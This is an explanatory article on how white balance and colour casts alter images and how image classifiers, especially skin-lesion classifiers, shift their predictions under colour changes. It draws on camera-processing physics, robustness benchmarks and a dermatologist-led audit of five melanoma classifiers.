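# Colour shifts, white balance and image classifiers: why colour can drive a diagnostic prediction

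## What is white balance, and how does it change an image?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as harmless mole or melanoma. It learns from labelled examples, and ordinary training does not specify which properties of the pictures it should use, so it may rely on colour. A colour shift is a change to an image's colours that leaves its shapes unchanged, and it can make some classifiers change their answer. A common cause is the camera's white balance, which scales the red, green and blue signals so that a white object looks white under the light of the scene. Wrong scaling leaves a colour cast, a tint over the whole image.

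A colour cast in a medical image can interfere with the evidence, because doctors use colour to diagnose. Redness suggests inflammation, and a mole with several colours is more suspicious than an evenly brown one. But the colour in the file also depends on the lamp, the camera and, for tissue under a microscope, the dye. A classifier receives only the combined colour, with no record of how much each factor contributed.

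### From the lamp to the sensor

Take a lamp shining on skin. The lamp emits a certain power at each wavelength, the skin reflects a certain fraction of it, and the sensor behind a red, green or blue filter responds more strongly to some wavelengths than to others. Afifi (2021), in *Image Color Correction, Enhancement, and Editing*, writes the value of colour channel c at one point of the image as

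I_c = ∫ ρ(λ) R(λ) S_c(λ) dλ

Here ρ is the lamp's power at wavelength λ, R is the surface's reflectance, S_c is the sensitivity of channel c, and the integral sums their product over the visible spectrum. If a single lamp lights the scene evenly, the formula simplifies to one multiplication per channel, I_c = R_c × ℓ_c, where R_c is the surface colour and ℓ_c is the light colour in that channel.

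A camera measures only the product of the incoming light and the surface's reflectance. A high red value can come from a red surface under white light or from a pale surface under reddish light, and the value alone is not enough to tell which. Human vision largely corrects for the colour of the light, so an apple looks red both at noon and under a light bulb. A camera sensor does not, so the light's tint remains in the raw image (the sensor's unprocessed readings).

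### What the camera does next

The review *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes the usual processing steps. Makers vary the order and keep many of the details secret, but a simplified version runs like this:

1. Each light-sensitive cell sits behind a filter of one colour, so the camera fills in the two missing colours at every pixel from the neighbouring cells.
2. The camera estimates the red, green and blue strength of the light and divides each channel by its own number. This is the white balance.
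3. A colour matrix, a 3×3 table of weights, converts the result from the sensor's own colours to a standard space. Filters differ between camera models, so each model needs its own matrix.
4. A look-up table adjusts the colours to the maker's taste, and a tone curve squeezes the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels into fewer.
5. The camera converts the image to sRGB, the standard colour space for screens, applies one more curve and saves the file, typically as a JPEG with 256 levels per channel.

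Most of the trouble starts in the second step, because the camera has to estimate the colour of the light from the picture. One old method, grey world, assumes that the average colour of any scene is grey, so it attributes any tint in the average to the light. This works tolerably for a street but fails for a close-up of skin, where the average really is pinkish. A camera that relied on grey world alone would turn the skin grey. Newer methods use other clues as well. *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography* (Afifi, Zhao, Punnappurath and co-workers, 2025) describes a method that combines the image's colours with the time and place of the photograph, since both narrow down what the light could have been.

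If the camera estimates the light wrongly in the second step, it will also use the wrong colour matrix in the third. According to *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction* (2026), cameras usually set this matrix by interpolating between two stored matrices, one calibrated for tungsten light and one for daylight, weighting them according to the estimated light.

A camera may not render white as white even if it estimates the light perfectly. Zhao, Afifi and Brown (2025), in *Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences*, point out that manufacturers often tune automatic white balance towards a look they prefer. The styling in the fourth step adds more variation. *Mobile Computational Photography* mentions separate adjustments for skin tones, and manufacturers that give the same camera model more vivid colours in some regions than in others. Two phones can therefore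 produce different colours when photographing the same mole under the same lamp, even when both work correctly.

### The von Kries model

The per-channel scaling in the second step follows a model of the eye that goes back to the physiologist Johannes von Kries. In the model, a change of light multiplies each linear channel by its own gain:

R → g_R × R,  G → g_G × G,  B → g_B × B

"Linear" means proportional to the amount of light. For white balance, Afifi fixes the green gain at 1 and sets the red and blue gains to the ratios G/R and G/B of the estimated light. A grey surface then has equal red, green and blue values.

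For example, a skin-coloured pixel might have correct linear values of 0.50 for red, 0.30 for green and 0.22 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the camera overestimates how blue the light is, it might apply 15 per cent too much red gain and 20 per cent too little blue gain. These errors multiply the correct values by 1.15, 1 and 0.80, which changes the pixel to (0.575, 0.30, 0.176).

To find the stored values, apply the sRGB curve. The International Color Consortium's *sRGB* entry gives it as

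C′ = 12.92 C, for C up to 0.0031308
C′ = 1.055 C^(1/2.4) − 0.055, for C above that

and a multiplication by 255 turns C′ into a level in an 8-bit file. The correct pixel comes out at about (188, 149, 129) and the wrongly balanced one at about (200, 149, 116). Both are plausible skin colours. The second is warmer, and a person who saw only that picture might well not notice anything wrong.

For simplicity, the example applies the gains to linear sRGB values. A camera applies them before the colour matrix, which mixes the channels, so a real error in the red gain also slightly changes green and blue. Three gains would describe a change of lamp exactly only under special conditions on the filters and the light, and *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction* notes that the true change is non-linear in a camera's own colour space. For moderate changes of light, the gains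 are still a reasonable first description and are easy to compute.

### Why a wrong white balance is hard to undo

Multiplying the channels of the stored file cannot fully reverse a white balance change, because of the tone curve. In the skin pixel, a 20 per cent cut in linear blue lowered the stored blue from 129 to 116, a drop of 10 per cent. In shadow, with a tenth of the light, the same cut lowers the skin's stored blue from 41 to 36, a drop of 12 per cent, so no single multiplier on the stored values restores both pixels.

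Inverting the sRGB curve, dividing by the wrong gains and reapplying the curve would correct an image's white balance only if the camera had applied no other curve. Afifi calls the belief that this works a long-standing misconception, because virtually no camera applies the sRGB curve alone. He took two wrongly balanced photographs in different picture styles, inverted the standard curve, corrected the white balance with the exact white values from a colour chart in the scene, and reapplied the curve. The results still differed visibly from a photograph that the camera had balanced correctly. Since the white values were exact, the difference points to the camera's private colour styling.

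Some of the information is also lost permanently. A red gain of 1.15 pushes every linear red value above about 0.87 past 1, the largest value the file can hold, so the camera records them all as 1. Dividing by 1.15 afterwards cannot restore the differences between them. Rounding to 256 levels loses a little more information everywhere.

Properly correcting a white-balance error requires a model of the processing the particular camera applied after white balancing, and users rarely have one. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) instead fit a polynomial that maps the colours of one finished version of a photograph to those of another. They use this method both to correct white-balance errors and to imitate them.

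### Why a hue rotation is not a change of lamp

Programmers also often alter colours by changing a pixel's hue, saturation and value (HSV). OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, gives the formulas for these in its *Color conversions* documentation. Value, V, is the largest of the three channels. Saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest channels, divided by V, so a grey has saturation 0. Hue is an angle on a colour circle with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. For a pixel whose largest channel is red, hue equals 60 × (G − B) / (V − smallest channel), plus 360 if the result is negative.

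A hue rotation adds the same angle to every pixel. A change of lamp behaves quite differently, as the gains from the worked example show when they act on four surfaces:

| Surface | Stored RGB before | Stored RGB after | Hue | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 188, 149, 129 | 200, 149, 116 | 20° → 24° | 0.31 → 0.42 |
| Green cloth | 129, 188, 149 | 138, 188, 134 | 140° → 116° | 0.31 → 0.29 |
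| Blue cloth | 129, 149, 188 | 138, 149, 170 | 220° → 219° | 0.31 → 0.19 |
| Grey card | 170, 170, 170 | 181, 170, 153 | none → 36° | 0 → 0.15 |

The skin's hue rises by a few degrees, the green cloth's falls by 24 degrees, and the blue cloth mainly loses saturation, so no single hue rotation can describe the change. This is clearest with the grey card. A hue rotation leaves it unchanged because grey has no hue, whereas a lamp's most recognisable effect is to tint greys.

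Large hue rotations also produce colours that no ordinary lamp would. Afifi and Brown give green skin and purple grass as examples of what common colour-altering methods generate, and show that such images do not resemble the colour casts from real white-balance errors. A classifier that fails on rotated hues is certainly sensitive to colour, but the failure is weak evidence of how well it would perform under a different examination lamp.

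HSV has a second drawback: equal steps in its numbers can look very unequal to the eye. The International Commission on Illumination, which sets the standards for measuring colour, designed CIELUV to reduce that problem. The CIE (2020) vocabulary describes it as an approximately uniform colour space, in which equal distances correspond roughly to equal visible differences. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The other two coordinates carry the colour, u* running roughly from green to red and v* from blue to yellow:

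u* = 13L*(u′ − u′n),  v* = 13L*(v′ − v′n)

The inputs are u′ = 4X / (X + 15Y + 3Z) and v′ = 9Y / (X + 15Y + 3Z), where X, Y and Z are standard measures of a light's effect on the human eye. The values for white are u′n and v′n, which OpenCV sets to 0.198 and 0.468, corresponding to daylight. Doubling all the light on a surface doubles X, Y and Z but leaves u′ and v′ unchanged. They therefore describe chromaticity, a colour's properties apart from its brightness.

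In these coordinates the skin pixel moves from about (65, 26, 19) to (66, 36, 29). Its u* and v* each rise by about 10, while its lightness hardly changes. Adding a fixed amount to u* across a whole image tints the greys too, so it resembles a colour cast more closely than a hue rotation does. It still differs from the effect of a lamp, which multiplies the channels instead of adding a constant.

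### From a score to a diagnosis

A classifier that separates melanoma from harmless moles outputs a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a class. With a threshold of 0.5, a mole that scores 0.48 is labelled harmless. If a warmer white balance raises the score to 0.53, the same mole is labelled melanoma.

Researchers often summarise a classifier's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the ranking of the cases, so it can miss some colour effects. For example, a colour shift that raised every score by 0.05 would leave AUC unchanged but push borderline moles over the threshold. The flip rate, which is the share of altered images whose predicted class differs from that of the original, would include those moles. But a flip can correct a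 mistake as well as cause one, so the two measures are most useful together.

The most common countermeasure is colour augmentation, randomly changing the colours of training images so that the model learns to rely less on colour. The changes can be hue rotations, channel gains or imitations of real white-balance errors, and the choice determines which colour shifts the training images include.

Research on this problem often uses two kinds of medical image: dermoscopy images and H&E slides. Dermoscopy photographs the skin through a lit, magnifying instrument that shows structures below the surface. H&E (haematoxylin and eosin) is the standard pair of dyes for tissue viewed under a microscope, and it turns cell nuclei blue-purple and other tissue pink. Much of the colour in a dermoscopy image comes from the skin itself, although the instrument supplies the light. Nearly all the colour on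 an H&E slide comes from the dyes, so the laboratory that prepared the slide affects its colours before any lamp or camera does.

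## How do ordinary image classifiers respond to wrong colours?

Researchers first tested the effect of wrong colours with everyday photographs. These make a cleaner test than medical images because a blue cast does not change the correct answer. If a classifier recognises a dog in the original photograph but not when only the colours change, it has made a mistake. Most of these tests use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They report top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct.

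### Imitating a camera's errors

Afifi and Brown wanted to measure how much accuracy ordinary networks lose when the white balance is wrong. They simulated white balance errors on existing ImageNet photographs, because photographing 1,000 classes again with badly set cameras would have been an enormous task. Web collections were little help because people tend to discard pictures with strong colour casts.

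Their method draws on a separate collection of 1,797 correctly balanced photographs. Each comes with ten further versions, covering five white-balance settings and two photo styles. The settings correspond to light of 2,850, 3,800, 5,500, 6,500 and 7,500 kelvin, roughly from a tungsten bulb to an overcast sky. For each correct photograph and each of its versions, Afifi and Brown fitted their polynomial from the correct colours (R, G, B) to the altered ones (R′, G′, B′):

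(R′, G′, B′) = M × (R, G, B, RG, RB, GB, R², G², B²)

The matrix M has three rows and nine columns. The products and squares allow a nonlinear mapping, which the three von Kries gains do not.

To alter a new photograph, the program summarises its colours in a histogram and finds the 25 photographs in the collection with the most similar colours. It then averages their matrices for the chosen setting and style, giving the closest matches the most weight, and applies the result to every pixel. The search ignores what the pictures show and compares only their colours. This is sensible because a matrix fitted to the greens of a forest might work badly on the colours of a face.

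Afifi and Brown applied this to ImageNet's validation set, the images reserved for testing. They left out 899 greyscale photographs and made ten versions of each of the others, for a total of 491,010 images.

### What the networks lost

Six well-known networks trained on the original ImageNet photographs lost similar amounts of top-1 accuracy when tested on images with wrong colours. AlexNet lost 11.2 percentage points, ResNet-50 11.1, ResNet-101 10.9, GoogLeNet 10.7, VGG-16 10.4 and VGG-19 10.2. A ResNet won the ImageNet competition in 2015 with far better accuracy than AlexNet, the 2012 winner, but the two ResNets tested were about as sensitive to colour as AlexNet.

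Segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, lost less. On ten versions each of 2,000 street, indoor and other scenes, two networks lost 2.4 and 2.6 points of pixel accuracy. They also lost 2.3 and 3.1 points of intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. Scores on this second measure were low to begin with, so a small loss in points can be a large share of the score. A third network, SegNet, fell from 20.8 to 18.0 per cent on it, losing about an eighth of its score.

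All these losses were measured with imitated casts. To test the effect of real camera processing, Afifi and Brown collected 518 raw photographs of the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They processed the raw files with software that closely reproduces a camera's processing, first with automatic white balance and then with various other settings. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 79.2 to 73.4 per cent, a loss of about 6 points. It had lost nearly 14 points on CIFAR-10's own pictures with imitated casts. The two sets contain different photographs, so the gap does not prove that imitated casts exaggerate the loss, but it is a reason not to treat the 10-point loss on ImageNet as typical for a badly set camera.

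The same experiment tested remedies. The table gives AlexNet's accuracy, in per cent, after training with different kinds of colour augmentation:

| Training images | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, imitated casts | Raw photographs, automatic balance | Raw photographs, other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.3 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| Random hue, saturation and value | 92.3 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 77.1 |
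| Random red, green and blue shifts | 92.2 | 87.2 | 79.1 | 77.9 |
| Imitated white-balance errors | 92.6 | 88.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 |

Training on images with imitated white-balance errors worked best. On CIFAR-10 this is partly because the same program altered both the training and the test images, as Afifi and Brown acknowledge. The raw photographs are a fairer test, and on them the method recovered 5.4 of the 5.8 points of accuracy lost. Training with crude random shifts of red, green and blue recovered 4.5 points, so most of the benefit came from varying the colours at all.

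Correcting the white balance of the test images, without retraining the network, raised accuracy on the wrongly balanced raw photographs from 73.4 to 77.2 per cent. Correcting the training images as well raised it to 78.4 per cent. The gains for segmentation were small. Adding images with simulated white balance errors to the training data raised SegNet's score under colour casts from 18.0 to 19.9 per cent.

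### Searching for the worst colour

A year before Afifi and Brown's paper, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, asked whether an attacker could recolour an image so that a classifier fails but a person still recognises the object. Their program rotates the hue of the whole image by a random angle, adds a random amount to its saturation and leaves value unchanged. It starts by changing only the hue, then gradually allows larger changes in saturation, and stops when the classifier makes an error or after 1,000 attempts.

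Under this search, the accuracy of a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6 to 5.7 per cent. The lower figure reflects the worst of up to 1,000 colour changes. A single random hue rotation fooled the network on just over 14 per cent of the images. The single rotation is closer to what happens by accident, because a camera's white balance error is not chosen to do the most harm.

Hosseini and Poovendran also attacked a network that other researchers had trained to withstand tiny, deliberately harmful changes to individual pixels. Its accuracy fell from 87.3 to 8.4 per cent, so this training did not protect it against colour changes. A VGG16 trained on recoloured images did much better and was 69.1 per cent accurate under the same attack, though its accuracy on ordinary images dropped to 89.9 per cent.

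*SCOOTER* (2025), which sets out a way to test such altered images on people, treats this as the first colour-based attack of its kind. Later attacks choose their colours more deliberately. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes ReColorAdv, which learns a single colour function to mislead the classifier and applies it to every pixel. ColorFool first divides the image into regions to treat colour-sensitive parts separately.

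### Rotating every hue

A more recent test applied the same hue rotations to every image instead of using a search. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained ResNet-34 in nine ways and tested each version on ImageNet with the hues rotated in steps of 36°. The ordinary version's accuracy dropped sharply at certain angles rather than declining evenly.

Kihara and colleagues were mainly interested in event cameras, sensors that record only changes in brightness, not colour. They took a "teacher" network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet and trained ResNet-34 to match the teacher's class probabilities, either alongside the usual labels or instead of them. Other versions were trained on images with added random noise, extra copies of ImageNet repainted in other styles, or images with small pixel changes calculated to cause errors (adversarial training).

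The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent for six of the nine versions. For rotated hues, Kihara and colleagues give the mean over ten angles, including 0° (no rotation). The table leaves out 0° and gives the mean over the other nine.

| Training of ResNet-34 | Original | Rotated hues | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| Random noise | 74.4 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| Repainted images | 72.2 | 61.2 | 62.5 |
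| Adversarial | 66.0 | 48.9 | 49.5 |
| Labels and event teacher | 69.7 | 64.9 | 64.6 |
| Event teacher only | 53.5 | 52.3 | 52.6 |

The ordinary network did about 2 points worse with rotated hues than with greyscale images. If it ignored colour, neither change would matter much. The extra loss from rotation suggests that wrong colours also count as evidence for wrong classes, because if the network were only missing information, greyscale should be at least as harmful. The difference is small, though, and the network may handle greyscale better because ImageNet contains some greyscale photographs.

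The adversarially trained network lost the most, about 17 points, which agrees with Hosseini and Poovendran's result on a similarly trained network. Kihara and colleagues suggest that such training discourages the use of fine texture and so may leave the network more dependent on colour. This network was also the most likely of the nine versions to classify by shape when shape and texture pointed to different classes. Training on repainted images also made the network rely more on shape, but left it about as sensitive to hue as before. A network can therefore rely more on shape than on texture and still depend heavily on colour.

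The version that learned only from the event teacher lost about 1 point, but it started out so much less accurate that the ordinary network was still more accurate on rotated images. Combining the teacher with labels was a better compromise, which lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on original images and raised it by 4.4 on rotated ones.

The three remaining versions learned from teachers trained on full-colour, greyscale or pure black-and-white images. The full-colour teacher made almost no difference. The version with the greyscale teacher scored highest on greyscale images, at 69.5 per cent, as expected given that its own training included greyscale pictures. It scored 74.6 per cent on the original images. The versions with greyscale and black-and-white teachers were both steadier than the ordinary network under hue rotation, but neither was clearly better than the version that combined labels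 with the event teacher.

### Do realistic casts do less harm?

There is only weak evidence for the expectation that realistic colour casts reduce accuracy much less than arbitrary hue rotations do. Afifi and Brown's two ResNets lost about 11 points with imitated casts, while Kihara and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-34 lost about 13 with hue rotation. When the same network was trained with a stronger recipe, hue rotation lowered its accuracy by 12 points, from 75.9 to 64.0 per cent.

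A difference of 1 or 2 points between networks trained differently is weak evidence. The average for imitated casts also understates the effect of strong casts, because one of the five white-balance settings usually looks close to the correct one, as Afifi and Brown note. The 6-point loss on the raw photographs suggests a larger gap, but that test had only ten classes. A proper comparison would apply both changes to the same images and test them on the same network. Until someone does that, it is safest to assume that strong but realistic casts can reduce accuracy nearly as much as arbitrary hue rotations.

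### Models that answer questions about images

Vision–language models take an image and a written question, and answer in words. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, tested 32 of them on 493 images with questions whose answers do not depend on colour. They made nine altered versions of each image by rotating the hue by 90°, 180° or 270° in one of three areas: the whole image, the object the question was about, or the largest region unrelated to the question. A model got credit for an image only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine altered versions.

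The best model, InternVL2.5-78B, passed the test on 86.2 per cent of the images, compared with 70.7 per cent for Gemini-2-flash and 46.2 per cent for GPT-4o. Larger models generally did better. All of these models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

The scores also don't measure how often a colour change flips an answer, because a model that gets the original wrong fails the image even if its answer never changes. Passing an image takes ten correct answers, so a model that was right 95 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to colour or to one another, would pass only about 60 per cent of the images. Some of GPT-4o's failures may therefore have come from general unreliability. Its score rose to 69.9 per cent on the same pictures when Liang and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step.

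These models can also give colour too little weight. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models had to name the colour of objects in images that contradict common sense, and most were right only around 30 per cent of the time. They may have answered with the colour an object usually has. With text, models can instead give colour too much weight. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* that colouring words in an image of a sentence changed how positive some models judged the sentence to be.

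### Which classes depend on colour?

Classes can differ widely around an average loss of 10 points. De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, cite earlier experiments in which recognising landscapes and wild animals such as deer, foxes and rabbits depended heavily on colour. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, examined all 1,000 ImageNet classes by removing one kind of information at a time. They turned images grey to remove colour, smoothed them to remove texture, and shuffled a grid of 36 patches to destroy local shape.

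For 94 per cent of the classes, a ResNet-50 depended more on local shape than on colour, and for 78 per cent it depended more on texture than on colour. The exceptions, for which it relied unusually heavily on colour, included sunglasses, ladles, coffeepots and chains. Few people would have guessed these, since most such objects, unlike lemons, have no characteristic colour. Intuition is evidently a poor guide to which classes are at risk, so a test needs to report results for each class.

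Burgert and colleagues also compared networks with people, using 800 easily recognised images in 16 broad categories. Twenty participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and kept 99.9 per cent of their accuracy when the pictures were in greyscale. The twelve networks kept between 86 per cent (MobileNetV3) and 99 per cent (EfficientNet). CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions, kept 98 per cent and resembled people most closely across all the tests.

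These losses are smaller than those in Kihara and colleagues' test, where the ordinary network kept only about 84 per cent of its accuracy in greyscale. Both the networks and the tasks differ between the tests. Colour may be needed to tell one breed of dog from another, but rarely to tell a dog from a car. But colour alone was of little use to the networks, which lost almost all their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues suppressed both shape and texture.

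Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on images of skin lesions, stained tissue, blood cells and retinas. Turning the images grey reduced accuracy substantially on most of these datasets, but only slightly on everyday photographs. Training may explain part of the difference. The networks for everyday photographs had first learned from ImageNet, while the medical ones started from scratch, and networks trained from scratch on everyday photographs were also more sensitive to colour. The tasks also differ, because doctors often use colour as one of the signs when they read medical images.

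## Do skin-lesion classifiers change their predictions when only colour changes?

Skin-lesion classifiers change their predictions when only colour changes, and the same tint can raise one classifier's melanoma score and lower another's. The most detailed evidence comes from *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a May 2023 preprint in which DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it that December under a new title.

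Turning medical images grey, as Burgert and colleagues did, removes colour that doctors use. Tinting the whole picture is a fairer test because the lesion and its diagnosis stay the same. DeGrave and colleagues first searched for anything in a picture that would alter a prediction. They found that colour was often involved, and then tested it directly.

### The five classifiers

| Classifier | Origin | Training images |
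|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Academic copy of a well-known 2017 classifier | Dermoscopy images and clinical photographs |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version gained European approval | Clinical photographs |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Unpublished |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Unpublished |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition | Dermoscopy images |

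Clinical photographs are taken with ordinary cameras, without a dermoscope. Colour sensitivity is a particular worry for the two apps because their users take pictures under whatever light they have. The dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author on the audit, said of such apps in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that "consumers really don't know what they're getting at this point".

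DeGrave and colleagues unpacked the apps' Android files, extracted the networks and rebuilt them in the same software as the other networks. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt Scanoma's outputs correlated at 0.99 with the original's, and the rebuilt SSCD's outputs matched the original's exactly when both versions prepared the images the same way. The audit therefore covers the networks inside the apps, but not the phone's camera or how a user frames the lesion.

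The competition winner combined 90 networks, too many to analyse. DeGrave and colleagues trained a smaller version in the same way, using three networks. It reached an AUC of 0.966 in cross-validation, compared with 0.985 for the original. Both versions combine their predictions for eight flipped and rotated copies of each image. This may make them less sensitive to small variations in position, but it cannot remove the effect of a tint, because all eight copies have the same tint.

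The audit used 20,260 dermoscopy images from the large public archive run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and 889 clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection drawn from online skin atlases. DeGrave and colleagues kept only images of melanomas and of harmless growths that resemble them, such as moles and the wart-like seborrhoeic keratoses. They also measured accuracy on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics that could not have been in any classifier's training data, and none of the classifiers performed satisfactorily on them.

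### How to make a counterfactual image

A counterfactual image is an image that a generative model has altered so that the classifier gives a different answer. If the altered image has fewer brown spots and a lower score, the spots may have contributed to the original prediction.

DeGrave and colleagues adapted an existing method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. They left the classifier fixed and trained a second network, the generator, which takes an image and a target score and returns an altered image. Training minimises a sum of three penalties:

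L = L_GAN + 3 L_rec + L_f

- L_f grows as the classifier's score for the altered image moves away from the target.
- L_GAN grows when a third network, the discriminator, can tell the altered image from a real photograph.
- L_rec measures how far the generator misses the original when it tries to reproduce it, either directly or by reversing its own alteration. This keeps the altered image close to the original.

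The factor of 3 sets how strongly the generator must preserve the original image. The suggested value in the earlier method was 100. DeGrave and colleagues gradually lowered the factor until they could see differences between the benign and malignant versions, so the size of the alterations depends partly on a setting they chose by eye.

For each original image, the generator produced a "benign" version with a target score of 0.05 and a "malignant" version with a target of 0.95. In one example, Scanoma scored them 0.08 and 0.94. Comparing the two generated versions is safer than comparing either with the original, because the generator might slightly tint everything it produces. Such a tint would appear in both versions and so would not count as a difference.

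The older method could have made findings about colour unreliable because its discriminator compared each altered image with real images that had received similar scores. If melanoma pictures in the dataset were pinker, the generator might add pink to match them, even if the classifier ignored pink. DeGrave and colleagues addressed this by having the discriminator compare altered images with real images regardless of their scores.

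To test the revised method, the researchers trained a classifier on images without dots, then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image before training the generators. The classifier could not have learned to associate the dot with melanoma, but the older method still altered the dot, while the revised method left it unchanged. This makes it more likely that a colour difference between two counterfactuals reflects the classifier's own behaviour, although a test with a single artificial mark cannot rule out every other side effect.

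The audit needed ten generators, one for each classifier on each of the two image collections. Each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

### What the dermatologists recorded

Two dermatologists who co-authored the audit examined the pairs independently. They first rejected images with visible flaws, and the team also dropped any pair whose two versions fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold. An original stayed in the study only if its counterfactuals passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 clinical photographs, and the team took 100 dermoscopy images to match.

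A program then showed the pairs in random order, with the benign version sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The dermatologists did not know which version was which, and the program mixed pairs from different classifiers. For each pair they answered two questions:

1. Which image looks more likely to be a melanoma?
2. What differs between the images, and in which image is it stronger?

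The dermatologists described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a list, and for the remaining pairs the dermatologists could choose from it or add new terms. Starting with free descriptions is useful for studying colour, because nobody had prompted them to look for a tint.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference between the benign and malignant versions for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The malignant version usually had the darker pigment, as a doctor would expect. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopy images, a type absent from its training, where the benign version had the darker pigment. The two versions also often differed in the number of colours in the lesion. The classifiers therefore use some of the same colour signs as dermatologists.

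The classifiers also responded to colour outside the lesion. For SIIM-ISIC, the dermatologists recorded a difference in the pinkness of the background skin in 42 per cent of dermoscopy pairs, the highest share among the five classifiers. Only darker lesion pigment came up more often for SIIM-ISIC. Pinker background skin was also among the ten most frequent differences for each of the other four.

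The dermatologists recorded reddened skin separately, as erythema. The pinkness they labelled often covered the whole image evenly, as a colour cast would. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature that treats such pinkness as a sign of melanoma. *More than skin deep*, an account of the audit from the University of Washington's Allen School, quotes DeGrave's explanation that it "could be due to an image's lighting or color balance". The account also reports that cooler and darker images influenced one classifier.

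That classifier was again SIIM-ISIC. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a dissertation that includes the audit, lists both differences under clinical photographs. SIIM-ISIC was trained only on dermoscopy images, so the result shows how it behaves on a type of image it wasn't trained on. Darker skin and dimmer light can also both make a picture darker, and the counterfactuals could not separate the two.

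A counterfactual usually alters several things at once, and the pink tint may have contributed only a little, so the figure of 42 per cent does not mean that the tint alone would change 42 per cent of the classifier's predictions. With about 100 images, chance could also move the figure by roughly 10 percentage points either way. The two dermatologists usually agreed on which attributes mattered and in which direction, but not on how often they occurred.

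Heat maps, the more common way to explain an image classifier, would probably not have revealed the tint. They mark the regions that most influenced a prediction, and a colour cast is not confined to one region. DeGrave and colleagues tried three kinds of heat map and learned little from them, except that the classifiers may focus on the lesion.

### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

Counterfactuals suggest which attributes matter, but a direct test changes one attribute and leaves the rest alone. Colour is much easier to change on its own than most of the attributes on the dermatologists' list, which no program could isolate reliably. For example, nobody can add an irregular pigment pattern to a mole and be sure that nothing else has changed.

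DeGrave and colleagues converted each of the 20,260 ISIC images from sRGB to CIELUV. They added the same offset to the colour coordinates u* and v* at every pixel, converted the image back and ran the classifiers again. The offsets lay on a circle of radius 20, so the test covered tints in all directions, including pink, yellow, green and blue. They left the lightness L* unchanged, so brightness did not affect the comparison.

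Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's average malignancy score and raised Scanoma's, the same directions as in the counterfactuals. Across all classifiers and tints, the largest change in average score was a fall of 0.17 for DeepDerm.

The two methods agree, which is strong evidence that the classifiers respond to the tint itself. The generator might have altered fine texture along with the colour without the dermatologists noticing, but the colour shift uses no generator and applies one simple rule to every pixel. A change in the average score over so many images is also very unlikely to be due to chance.

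The evidence for cooler and darker images is weaker. DeGrave shifted colours only in dermoscopy images, but the cooler tint had appeared in clinical photographs. To test brightness, DeGrave altered the clinical photographs in three ways, and the conclusions varied considerably with the method. The largest change in an average score ranged from 0.06 to 0.21.

### Why did the same tint have opposite effects?

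A tint can change a classifier's prediction even when what it has learned about lesions is correct. Suppose a classifier correctly learns that certain reds and blues inside a lesion are suspicious. If it uses the colours in the image file without correcting for the light, a colour cast will change its score, because it treats the effect of the light as part of the lesion's colour.

The opposite responses are harder to explain this way. If pinkness were a dependable sign of melanoma, classifiers that had learned it from good data should respond in the same direction. More likely, each learned a different association from its own training images. In one collection, the clinic that supplied most of the melanomas may have used a camera that took pinker pictures, while in another, the pinker camera may have photographed mostly harmless moles. Pinkness would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts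 the label in the dataset but is not a sign of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues also suspect differences in how clinics took or processed the images.

A later audit, which used a program called MONET to label the contents of more than 70,000 ISIC images, supports this reading. According to *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, the links between image features and malignancy differed between sources within the archive. Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) gives the example of orange stickers placed beside the lesion. Images with these stickers mostly showed benign lesions, perhaps because doctors often used the stickers with children, who rarely have melanoma.

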